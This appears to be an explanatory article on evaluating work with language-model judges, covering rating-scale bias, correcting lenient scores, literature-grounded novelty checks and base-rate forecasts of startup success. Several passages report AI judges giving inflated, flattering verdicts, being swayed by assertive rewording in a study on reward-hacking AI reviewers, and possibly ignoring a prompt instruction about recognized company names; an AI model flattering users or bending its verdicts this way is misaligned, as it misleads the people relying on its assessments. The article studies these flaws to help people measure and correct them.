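Trying both prompts is useful because rejections are more informative under the ordinary, lenient prompt and approvals are more informative under the strict one. On average, the lenient judge was 3.2 times as likely to reject an unsound proposal as a sound one (26.0% against 8.2%), but only 1.2 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one. With the strict prompt, the judge was 1.8 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one. A manuscript that fails even the ordinary prompt probably has a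 real problem, and one that passes the strict prompt deserves modest praise.

### Redesigned scales

Changing the rating scale is another easy adjustment. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six existing tests on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on each. Models and people agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10, which is close to the scale many people ask chatbots to use. However, the best scale varied between tests. On subjective tasks such as judging summaries, a model's scores could differ noticeably between scales, even after the researchers converted them to the same range.

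The numbers on a rating scale can also influence a judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the description of each quality level but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst. A judge that followed the descriptions would reach the same verdicts either way. The researchers also ran the original version twice to account for ordinary inconsistency. On 1,600 summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its own scores 90% of the time, but its verdicts matched only 65% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4's figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven judges and five tests, reversing the numbers lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of 35 cases.

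Kim and colleagues suggest scoring a work twice, once with 5 as the best score and once with 1 as the best, then converting the reversed score back and averaging the two. Suppose a manuscript deserves a 3, and a judge biased toward high numbers gives it a 4 on both scales. The reversed 4 converts to a 2, so the average is 3. Averaging doesn't correct a bias toward favorable verdicts, because a judge with that bias might give the manuscript a 4 on the normal scale and a 2 on the reversed one, which converts to a 4 and leaves the average at 4. Comparing the normal score with the converted one can therefore help a user tell which bias a judge has. The researchers found that averaging made the results depend less on the direction of the scale without reducing agreement with people.

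### Correcting scores afterward

A user who has some works with expert scores can leave the prompt alone and correct the judge's numbers. In the five-manuscript example, the line that best predicts the experts' scores from the model's is

corrected score = 5 + 3 × (model score − 7)

The 5 is the experts' average score and the 7 is the model's. The slope is 6 / 2 = 3, where 6 is the sum of the products of the paired distances from those averages and 2 is the sum of the model's squared distances. The correction changes the model's scores from 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 to 2, 5, 5, 5 and 8.

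The average is now right, the spread is nearly right, and the typical error falls from 2 points to 0.4. But the three middle manuscripts are still tied, as they would be after any rescaling. To separate them, the user needs more information from the judge. Averaging repeated ratings might give 7.1 for one of them and 6.9 for another, which the formula would turn into 5.3 and 4.7. The slope also triples any random variation in the model's scores, which is another reason to average them first.

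A correction can also use information other than the judge's score. If a judge overrates long manuscripts, for instance, the user can add a term for length, and three tied manuscripts of different lengths would get different corrected scores. The new order will be more accurate only if length affects the judge's errors as the term assumes.

Converting scores by matching the experts' average and spread, as a grant funder might, gives almost the same answer here as the best prediction, with a slope of 3.2 instead of 3. The gap is much larger for a weak judge. If the model's correlation with the experts were 0.35 instead of 0.95, matching the spread would still use a slope of 3.2, but the best prediction would use about 1.1. A manuscript that the model scored 8 would then get 8.2 from matching and 6.1 from the best prediction, which stays closer to the experts' average because the model's score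 is weak evidence. Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive forecasts works the same way.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) proposes matching the whole distribution of the judge's scores to the experts'. A manuscript whose score is higher than 80% of the judge's scores gets the score that is higher than 80% of the experts' scores. Test designers use a similar method to make scores from different exams comparable. This method can correct a judge that bunches its scores only at the top of the scale, which a straight-line correction can't. However, even a judge that ranked manuscripts at random would end up with exactly the experts' distribution of scores.

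Correcting the level takes fewer expert scores than correcting the spread. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.35 with the experts and both sets of scores vary as much as in the example. With 30 scored manuscripts, the estimate of the judge's average error has a standard error of about 0.34 points. The slope of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.54, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 2.2. With so few manuscripts, the user can remove most of the leniency but can't tell how much the expert score rises with each extra point from the judge.

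Shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount can still be worthwhile. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared four judges with human raters on 31 criteria. On essays by English learners, between 97% and 99.5% of the judges' errors were scores that were too low. With the best constant shift applied to each set of scores, the judges came within 5 percentage points of the human benchmark for agreement on 27 criteria. No constant shift was enough for the others, which included whether a long answer was factual and whether a conversation was informative or engaging, and being engaging matters more than grammar to someone judging a novel.

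### Using a correction on another model or field

A correction describes one judge's errors on one kind of work. Suppose the user switches from the lenient model in the example to a perfect judge, which scores the five manuscripts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The old formula would turn these scores into −10, −4, −1, 2 and 8, putting the three weakest manuscripts below the bottom of the scale. Switching to the better judge would make the results far worse until the user replaced the formula.

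Real judges differ enough for this to matter. Among the essay judges that Sunkavalli compared, a user who applied one judge's correction to another could be wrong by a fifth of the scale, and the error wouldn't show in the judges' correlations with human scores, which were similar. On another collection of essays, the judges' average scores varied 8 to 15 times as much as the differences between two trained human raters would predict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can change when the judge does, even if the work stays the same. A company that updates its chatbot may therefore invalidate a correction without the user noticing.

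Changing the field causes a similar problem. If the user applied the formula for unpublished manuscripts to a prize shortlist, a book that deserved its 7 would drop to a 5. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found good support for a straight-line correction in retail calls, where both judges' scores correlated above 0.9 with human scores. It still recommends fitting a separate correction for each field and each quality measured. For manuscripts, this would mean separate corrections for prose and plot, and for crime novels and literary fiction, each with its own set of expert scores.

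Few authors have that many scored manuscripts. They can more realistically keep a few anchor works and have the model rate them again after every update. If the scores change, the old correction no longer applies.

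## Judging originality against earlier work

An idea is original only if nothing close to it already exists, which a judge can't confirm by reading the idea alone. Even a perfectly corrected score can't show whether somebody has already written the same book. The judge has to search the reference class, which here is all earlier work, for a comparison set.

A single close precedent can show that an idea is not original, but a search that finds nothing only makes a precedent less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a precedent exists, and a search would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 29% (0.2/0.7). With a search that would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. A model judging from memory in effect relies on a search of unknown quality, and it may not recognize an old idea under a new name.

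Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025) measured how much a search for similar papers helps a language model judge novelty in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*. Their novel cases were 80 papers from the 2024 NeurIPS conference whose novelty the organizers had praised. Their non-novel cases were 99 of the most cited NeurIPS papers from 2015 to 2020, whose ideas many researchers have since taken up. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed the conference's reviewing guidelines without a search, its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. When it was also given the ten most similar papers, its AUC was 0.81. On a similar set of medical papers, its AUC was only 0.62 with the search.

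The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. In the test without a search, the researchers used the model's overall rating of each paper. The non-novel cases were the most cited papers from a leading conference, which deserve a high overall rating. They include "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most of today's language models.

### How a literature-grounded check works

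Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that has produced public reports on more than 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A person could follow the same steps:

1. Split the work into claims. The model states the paper's main task in 5 to 15 words and picks out one to three contributions that the authors say are new.
2. Search for each claim. The model writes three queries for the task and three for each contribution, using different terminology in each.
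3. Select the nearest earlier works. The system removes duplicates, less relevant results and anything published after the paper. In one example, this reduced 2,328 results to 73 papers.
4. Compare claim by claim. The model checks each contribution against the full text of the closest papers, since an abstract may leave out the detail that matters.
5. Report the closest match and what differs, with quotations as evidence.

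The date limit in the third step matters because authors can't know about later work. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, uses a similar limit when it checks reviewers' claims about novelty.

Zhang and colleagues built the system around real papers partly because models that rely on memory can cite papers that don't exist. A model can still misquote a real paper, so the system also checks quotations against the source. *NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) does the same, and doesn't count a quotation as decisive evidence unless it matches the source. A match shows only that the passage exists, so someone still has to decide whether it describes the same idea as the new work.

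### Tests against human judgments

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, tested a checker that compares an idea with ten papers. Two of the researchers had labeled ideas as novel or not novel, using only the papers supplied. They counted an idea as novel if it differed from every paper in purpose, method or the way it would be tested, combined these in a new way, or applied them to a new field. This standard is generous, because a known method with a new test would pass.

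On 32 test ideas, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 81% of the time when its prompt included 15 labeled examples, compared with 68% for a simple prompt. The best competing prompt reached 78%, a difference of one idea. The same two people labeled the examples and the test ideas, so GPT-4o may have learned their particular standard from the examples.

The search made a much bigger difference. On 58 ideas that were known not to be novel, the full system gave the right verdict 90% of the time. It ranked papers by whether they shared the idea's purpose, method, test and field of application. When the researchers ranked papers by general relevance instead, accuracy fell to 14%, even though about eight of the ten papers were the same on average. Missing one or two key papers was apparently enough to make a known idea look new. (A checker that rejected everything would have scored 100% on this test,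 so it doesn't show how often the system wrongly rejects new ideas.)

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, used 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers had discussed novelty. Their system gathers the papers each submission cites, searches for others and compares the submission with the 20 closest. It reached the same conclusion as a human reviewer 75% of the time, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed 63% of the time.

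That doesn't make the system better than a reviewer. GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the human reviews into a standard form and then judged whether the two agreed. In a smaller check, three PhD students preferred the system's assessment to the human one in 36% of comparisons and called it a tie in 41%. The system was also lenient, giving a more favorable assessment than the reviewer in 16% of cases and a less favorable one in 3%. A second human reviewer was more favorable in 7% and less favorable in 15%.

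Tian and Liang's system scores novelty from 1 to 5. They tested it on 50 papers, ten at each score, with labels based on conference reviews. The average error was 1.16 points for the best version and 1.48 for the worst. Giving every paper a 3 would have produced an average error of 1.2, so only the best version did better, and only slightly.

The labels came from RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026). Models tested on it gave reasons much like the experts' but quite different scores, and they avoided both ends of the scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also found that models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 even when they were given the related work, so supplying a comparison set doesn't eliminate range compression.

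### Distance between texts

Another approach measures novelty by comparing embeddings instead of asking a model for a verdict. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can treat a work as more novel the further its embedding is from the closest embeddings of earlier works.

Distances aren't comparable between fields, because papers in some fields lie closer together than in others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average distance to the five nearest papers had an AUC of 0.86 on computing papers and 0.70 on medical ones, but only 0.36 when they mixed the two. They therefore proposed a relative measure. For each text *x*, it calculates

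*D*(*x*) = the average distance from *x* to its 50 nearest papers

and then scores an idea by comparing it with its 100 nearest neighbors:

score = the percentage of those neighbors whose own *D* is no larger than the idea's

If an idea has a *D* of 0.30 and 85 of its neighbors have a *D* of 0.30 or less, it scores 85. In a sparser field where only 10 neighbors do, an idea with the same distance scores 10. This measure kept an AUC of 0.80 on the mixed set.

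A measure of how isolated a text is doesn't necessarily measure originality, since a page of nonsense could be isolated too. "Attention Is All You Need" has many close neighbors because many researchers built on it, while a new manuscript hasn't had time to attract imitators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their non-novel papers may have been too easy to identify.

Measuring novelty by distance from earlier work can rank questions in the wrong order. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions reconstructed from published papers with questions that models wrote from the same background reading. The published questions were closer to the background papers, so they would score as less novel on a distance measure. But when two experts compared 50 of them with GPT-5.5's questions, one found the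 published question less obvious in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. The experts described many of the model's questions as narrow.

Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of the same comparisons. Seeing the questions side by side didn't help, and in the full study it made the judges favor the models' questions more often. Gemini did better when the researchers made a more specific request, to rate from 0 to 3 how closely each question stuck to a single source. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the published ones 0.47.

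In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested novelty measures by changing the earlier work that papers were compared against. A paper's novelty score should fall when a copy of it is added to that work. With two distance measures, including Wang and colleagues', scores fell almost every time a copy or paraphrase was added. But when Liu and Zhai scattered a quarter of a paper's claims across several other papers, scores fell in only 66% of cases with one measure and 53% with the other.

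They also examined a system in which a language model reads a paper alongside related ones. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When the researchers replaced the related work with material for an unrelated paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The model was probably judging the paper's general quality from its title and abstract. A user can run the same check by swapping the comparison set for an irrelevant one. If the verdict stays the same, the model isn't using the comparison.

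### Old ideas in new words

A search for earlier work can fail because another field uses different words for the same idea. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) addresses this by training a search tool on rephrased, partial and extended versions of each idea. Tian and Liang describe what a method does in general technical terms and leave out its name. Their search covers only titles and abstracts, so it can miss an overlap that appears only in a paper's methods section.

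An author's claims of novelty can also sway a judge. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted for assessment. About 17% of the abstracts contained a phrase such as "the first time" or "a novel approach". ChatGPT, which saw only titles and abstracts, rated articles with such phrases 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality but only 0.002 for rigor.

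This doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores, because authors who claim to be first sometimes are. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause. In its experiment, models rewrote 120 conference papers to make the claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Across five AI reviewers, assertive versions scored an average of 0.19 points higher than the originals, and cautious versions 0.35 points lower. The effects varied between reviewers, and some rewrites may have changed the substance of a claim. Still, cautious wording seems to lower scores more than assertive wording raises them, so it would be sensible to remove phrases about novelty before asking for a verdict.

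### When novelty counts against a work

Models can also undervalue new ideas. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study by Machado (2026) in which ChatGPT-4o compared pairs from 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and chose which to fund. Proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel were more likely to get funding from the humans, but not from the model. The sample was small, and the model may have given no credit for novelty rather than penalized it.

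Human reviewers don't always reward novelty either. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that novel grant proposals tend to get lower ratings, and that scientists who did novel work fared worse in a Swiss funding program. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to proposals and found that scores varied with novelty. A model trained on human reviews could have learned the same tendency.

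Afzal and colleagues also warn that their system's consistent criteria might miss a contribution that changes a field. It therefore helps to ask separately how a work differs from the closest precedent and whether that difference is valuable.

### A verdict that changes

Imagine a proposal for "doubt-driven reading", a system that answers patients' medical questions and searches journals only when it is unsure. A model without a search tool calls it "highly original" and gives it a 5 out of 5. A search for "doubt-driven reading" finds nothing, but a search for systems that look up information when they are uncertain leads to three earlier papers (also imaginary):

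| The author's claim | Closest earlier work | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| The system searches only when it is unsure | Paper A describes a system that does this | Nothing |
| It searches less often when searching is expensive | Paper B, about databases, uses the same rule | Paper B's system doesn't estimate its own uncertainty |
| It answers patients' questions | Paper C uses Paper A's method for doctors' questions | The people asking |

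The first claim is no longer new. The remaining contribution is to apply Paper B's rule to Paper A's system and test it on a different group of people. This lowers the originality score from 5 to 3 on the RINoBench scale, where a 3 covers meaningful new combinations and modest extensions. The proposal may still be worth carrying out, since a useful study doesn't need a new method.

The author might now say that the real innovation is showing patients how unsure the system was. That claim needs checking against the same three papers. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an earlier paper containing the central idea of the proposal each model was about to write. In 137 of 175 proposals, the model identified the paper as relevant, but it correctly credited the paper with the idea in only 61. In 71 proposals, the model claimed some other feature as new, but the paper already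 contained that feature in 37 of those cases.

Attaching the earlier paper and asking for a revision fixed 39% of the proposals that needed correction. The rate rose to 72% when a model first matched each claim to a passage in the earlier paper and checked whatever the proposal still claimed as new. These were tests of writing rather than judging, but a judge that sees a precedent could make the same mistake.

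### Novels and products

No database lists every novel by its plot, and unpublished manuscripts are mostly unavailable. A novel also has no bibliography. When Afzal and colleagues left out the papers that authors had cited and relied on keyword searches, the ten closest papers overlapped by only 32% with those from the full search. A novelist can partly make up for the missing bibliography by listing the books that influenced the manuscript and asking librarians and keen readers of the genre for others.

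The claims to check could concern the premise, structure, narrator and setting. A manuscript tends to seem more original when it is described in more detail. Thousands of novels are about a detective who returns home, but perhaps none is about a detective who returns to a drowned village to investigate her own adoption. The user should describe the manuscript and the earlier books at the same level of detail, and choose that level before searching. Voice and style are harder to search for, so somebody has to read the closest books.

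Comparing two different searches gives a rough estimate of how many works both missed. Suppose a model finds ten novels with the same premise and a librarian finds eight, with four on both lists. The model found half of the librarian's books, so it probably found about half of all such books, which suggests a total of about twenty. The two lists contain fourteen different books, so about six are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both searches find famous books more easily than obscure ones.

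Records of earlier product ideas have similar gaps. Patents and app stores cover some attempts, but a product that failed before launch may have left no public record. For a novel or a product, a model should therefore name the closest match and say where it searched. It should say "I found no close match in these catalogs" rather than "highly original," so that the user can check the claim and add to the search.

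## Estimating market prospects from base rates

A product's originality doesn't determine how well it will sell. When an inventor asks a model about a product's market prospects, an answer like "this could be big" is too vague to check. To turn it into a probability, the user has to define "big", set a deadline, choose a reference class, find its base rate, and adjust that rate for evidence about the particular product.

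### Definitions and deadlines

A startup's chance of success depends heavily on how success is defined. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1.9% for startups at their earliest stage, counting only companies that sold or went public for more than $500 million, or that raised more than that. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier test, which is whether a startup raised a Series A round, usually its first large investment. Of 259 startups that venture capital funds were watching in 2021, 25% had done so by September 2025. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) looks for the same kind of round within 18 months of a launch on Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products, and finds that only 0.78% of 67,292 launches led to one. A model asked for "the success rate of startups" could give any of these figures and be right about some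 group of companies.

Deadlines matter when estimating a company's chance of failure, because companies take time to fail. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) studied 243 investments by a British fund. The fund had written off 43 of the 142 investments that were at least three years old, but none of the 73 it had made in the past two years. The newer companies weren't necessarily better, but a judge that simply preferred them would have seemed good at spotting failures.

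### The odds calculation

The adjustment for evidence is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among successes as among failures. The rule is

odds with the evidence = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 1.9% gives odds of 0.019/0.981, or 0.0194. If the evidence is four times as likely for successes as for failures, the odds become 0.0776, and the chance of success is 0.0776/1.0776, or about 7.2%. With a base rate of 9%, the same evidence raises the odds from 0.0989 to 0.396, which gives a chance of about 28%.

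Counting companies gives the same answer. Suppose 40% of successful startups had paying customers before launch, compared with 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 startups, 19 succeed, and about 8 of those had early customers. The other 981 fail, and about 98 of those had early customers. So about 106 startups had early customers, and only about 8 of them succeed. Early customers are fairly strong evidence of success, but a startup that has them is still much more likely to fail because there are so many more failures than successes.

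A model's enthusiasm is also evidence, but it can be weak. Praise from the twelve models that judged research proposals, for example, had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If a model's praise for startups were equally indiscriminate, it would raise a 1.9% chance to only 2.3%.

### Forecasting which founders succeed

VCBench tests whether models can identify successful founders from their careers before they started the company. It contains 9,000 profiles, mostly of Americans who founded companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, jobs and any earlier companies they sold or took public, but leaves out names, places and exact dates. A founder counts as successful if the company met the $500 million test. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start, then had no sale, public listing or substantial further funding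 within eight years.

Chen and colleagues included 810 successes, or 9%, because a realistic share would have left too few to measure. They tested nine models, five of which appear in the table. The second and last columns are calculated from the published results. The last column assumes that, in a pool where 1.9% of founders succeed, a model would pick the same share of the successful founders and the same share of the unsuccessful ones as it did in the test.

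| Model | Founders picked | Successes found | Picks that succeeded (9% pool) | Picks that would succeed (1.9% pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 16.2% | 29.1% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 53.7% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 59.1% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 59.0% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 69.1% | 12.6% | 2.7% |

The share of founders that each model picked ranged from about one in 200 to almost half. A pick by Gemini 2.5 Flash is very weak evidence. DeepSeek-V3's picks seem to be strong evidence, but that estimate is based on only about 40 of them. GPT-4o's picks have a likelihood ratio of 4.2, close to the one in the worked example.

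Chen and colleagues also compared the models with investors. GPT-4o's picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in the benchmark. Companies chosen by leading venture capital firms succeeded 2.9 times as often as the market average (5.6% against 1.9%), and those chosen by Y Combinator, a startup program, succeeded 1.7 times as often. Chen and colleagues conclude from these ratios that most of the models beat the investors.

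They also warn that the multipliers may not transfer to the real world. A perfect judge can do at most 11 times better than average when 9% of founders succeed, and at most 53 times better when 1.9% do. By the calculation in the table, GPT-4o's multiplier would rise from 3.2 to 3.9 in a realistic pool.

Other differences favor the models. A company that sold for $50 million fits neither VCBench's definition of success nor its definition of failure. Investors meet many such companies, whose founders probably resemble successful founders more than the founders of outright failures do. Investors also can't choose freely from the whole market, because they compete for the best startups and never hear about some of them.

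*VCBench*'s 9% success rate is easy to misuse. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes a statistical model whose picks succeeded 25.1% of the time on the benchmark, and calls this roughly 13 times better than the average venture capital fund. That figure compares the picks with a market success rate of 1.9%, although they came from a pool where 9% succeeded. The picks did only 2.8 times better than the benchmark's average.

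VCBench ranks models by F0.5, which combines the share of picks that succeed with the share of successes found, giving more weight to the first. Picking every founder would score 11%. *From Ideas to Actions* (Qu, 2026) reported in September that GPT-4o still led the general-purpose models on the public leaderboard with 25.7%. This may mean only that few newer models have been entered. Verifiable-RL, a system trained for the task, led overall with 36.6%.

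A simple rule can match the general-purpose models. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, scored 28.9% on 900 of the profiles by picking every founder who had already sold a company or taken one public. In a larger set of 3,600 profiles, 22.8% of founders with one such exit succeeded, so one exit has a likelihood ratio of about 3 and would raise a 1.9% chance of success to 5.5%.

Among founders with two exits, 60% succeeded. But only 106 founders in the dataset had any exit, and 24.5% of them succeeded, so the 60% must be three founders out of five. Earlier exits would not have identified most of the successes, since 84% of the successful founders had none.

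Models don't always judge commercial prospects favorably. Qu gave a model short descriptions of 396 startups, 96 of which later succeeded by a looser definition that included reaching a Series B round. The model recommended only eight, and seven of those succeeded. The descriptions included company names, and the model may not have followed the prompt's instruction to ignore any it recognized.

Qu's full system, which also searched for evidence about the market and competitors, recommended far more startups. On the half of the startups that Qu hadn't used to tune it, 53% of its recommendations succeeded. But Qu had raised the share of successes in this test to 24%, compared with 8.7% of the companies with a clear outcome in the full collection. At that lower rate, about 25% of the system's recommendations would succeed.

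### Scores that can only go down

DealsFlow is designed to correct leniency directly. The British fund uses it to read pitch decks, the slides that founders show investors. A model (GPT-6 Luna in the tests) scores each startup from 0 to 100 in six categories, and a program computes a weighted average.

Two checks can then lower the scores but never raise them. The first caps scores in factual categories such as market size and customer growth. For an early-stage company, the cap is 78 unless an outside source or the company register supports the higher score. The second is a "sceptic", a separate request that shows the model its scores and evidence and asks it to look for contradictions. The program accepts reductions of up to 20 points per category.

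Tang and Carson tested the system on the 142 older investments. In this table, the correlation is between the rankings by score and by financial return, and the AUC is the chance that a surviving investment scored higher than one the fund wrote off.

| Version | Correlation | AUC | Average score, write-offs | Average score, returns above 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.38 | 0.68 | 67.5 | 79.8 |
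| Ceiling only | 0.38 | 0.68 | 66.9 | 78.4 |
| Sceptic only | 0.44 | 0.71 | 63.3 | 78.6 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.71 | 62.7 | 77.2 |

The sceptic lowered the scores of write-offs by about four points and those of the best investments by about one, so it did more than make the model harsher overall. The ceiling made little difference. Tang and Carson didn't test a second review that could also raise scores, so the benefit may come from reviewing twice rather than from the rule against increases. The scores also aren't probabilities, since investments that more than doubled in value had an average score of 77, but only 22 of the 142 investments (15%) more than doubled.

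### How hindsight inflates the results

DealsFlow's scores tracked outcomes, but Tang and Carson acknowledge that they didn't control for hindsight. The web searches had no date limit, and the company register showed each company's current status, which could reveal that it had closed. GPT-6 Luna's training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes.

The system found outside support for 64% of the factual categories of investments that more than doubled, compared with 38% for write-offs. This gap could be a sign of the problem, since successful companies get more press coverage later, but real progress before the fund invested would also produce it. Scoring companies only by how much outside support they had gave a correlation of 0.22, so outside support doesn't account for the whole result. The model's other judgments could still have drawn on the same later information.

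Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of hindsight can matter a lot. When they hid only the founders' names, 46% of GPT-4o's picks succeeded, compared with 29% when they also hid details such as employers and dates. OpenAI's o3 found 21% of the successes instead of 7%. The fuller profiles also contained more useful information, but the researchers suspect that recognizing the founders explains more of the improvement.

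Medical forecasts have the same problem. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUC of 0.92 at forecasting the completion of late-stage cancer trials, but every trial in the test had reached its main completion date before the model's training data ended.

DIALECTIC, which had models argue for and against investing in each startup, used stricter controls. Bae and colleagues limited web searches to the period before each startup's first funding announcement and used archived copies of company websites. On the 130 startups set aside for the final test, DIALECTIC's ranking scored 0.24. A random ranking would score about 0.25 on the same measure, which is the share of those startups that succeeded.

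Bae and colleagues say the system matched human investors, but the investors had backed only six of the 259 startups, and two of those six succeeded. The poor result makes it more important to test DealsFlow on new applications, though it doesn't prove that DealsFlow depended on hindsight, since the two studies used different companies and definitions of success.

### Telling a model to start from the base rate

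If base rates are informative, telling a model to start from one should improve its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 prompts, 100 questions about events in late 2024 and four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One prompt asked how often similar events had happened and told the model to adjust from there. Another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

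The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averaged between 0.21 and 0.23 for the four models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. In a simple comparison with a plain prompt, the two base rate prompts improved the score by 0.016 and 0.019, both statistically significant. In the main analysis, which accounted for the same questions and models appearing repeatedly, the gains fell to 0.011 and 0.014 and could easily have been due to chance.

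Base rates could help little with some of the questions. One was whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on December 15 than a week earlier, and the base rate for that is probably close to 50%. Base rates should help more with forecasts of rare outcomes, such as a $500 million sale.

Prompting models to use "Bayesian reasoning", the method behind the odds calculation, clearly made their forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 0.030. The forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt, but were no more accurate. A likely reason is that the models had to make up the likelihood ratios, and the calculation can't correct a bad ratio. If the evidence has a ratio of 2 but a model guesses 8, a 1.9% chance becomes 13% instead of 3.7%.

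The second part of the study added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and combined several prompts. No combination reliably improved the forecasts. A prompt written by expert forecasters, which asked for odds under different assumptions about related events, also made them worse.

Newer forecasting systems still include the advice. *AlphaBet* (2026) and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tell models, in almost the same words, to set the base rate before considering the details of a case. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that systems that search for information have approached human accuracy on some sets of questions. That doesn't show that the base rate instruction helped, because such systems differ from a plain model in many other ways.

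PHBench gives more direct evidence about 2026 models. Ihlamur and colleagues gave three Gemini models eleven facts about each Product Hunt launch, such as its category, votes and daily rank. They left out the product's name, so the models were unlikely to recognize it. They also told the models that 0.78% of launches lead to a Series A round within 18 months. The average estimate was 0.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

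These averages are close to the true rate, but the models were worse at ranking individual launches. Their AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. The regression had a large advantage because it was trained on 47,071 other launches from the same years and used more information about each one. Still, a model can evidently use a supplied base rate to get the average right without reliably identifying which products have better prospects.

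A forecaster who only repeats the base rate is therefore the right benchmark, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses one to judge forecasts on prediction market questions. This benchmark is hard to beat for rare outcomes. If 1.9% of startups succeed, answering 1.9% every time gives a Brier score of 0.019. That looks much better than the scores of about 0.21 in the prompt experiment, even though the forecaster knows nothing about any particular startup.

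### Supplied, recalled and invented rates

PHBench supplied a base rate that researchers had counted, so it doesn't show whether models can find one themselves. A model working from memory may invent a plausible number or recall a real figure for the wrong class. For example, a model trained on text about VCBench might give 9% as the startup success rate, when the researchers chose that share for their test. In the odds calculation, using 9% instead of 1.9% turned a 7% chance into 28%.

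*Forecast-Dojo* warns models in its prompt not to invent details, but neither it nor *AlphaBet* asks for the source of the rate in its base rate instruction. A user can ask for the source, the number of cases, the period they cover and the definition of success. If the model can't provide these, the user should treat the rate as a guess and repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower one. Looking up the rate and putting it in the prompt is safer, since models seem to repeat a supplied rate accurately (in OptimismBench, all of them did so exactly).

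A prompt can also supply the cases themselves. One in *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) shows the model similar companies and whether each raised a Series A round within a year of its first funding. The share of successes among these companies is a base rate only if nobody chose the companies by outcome. A user who shows five successes and five failures for balance should state the real rate separately, or the model may start from 50%.

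### Apps and books

Most apps and books never attract venture capital, and their sales figures are often private. For an app, the Product Hunt data are a starting point. A Series A round followed from 2.41% of finance app launches and 2.22% of launches that ranked first for the day, compared with 0.78% of all launches. The likelihood ratios are therefore about 3.1 for finance apps and 2.9 for first-ranked launches. Multiplying the overall odds by both ratios gives a finance app that ranked first about a 6.7% chance of raising a Series A.

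Multiplying is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among successes and among failures. If finance apps that raise money are mostly the ones that rank first, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice. Counting only finance apps that ranked first would avoid this, but the whole collection contains 528 funding rounds, so very few would be left.

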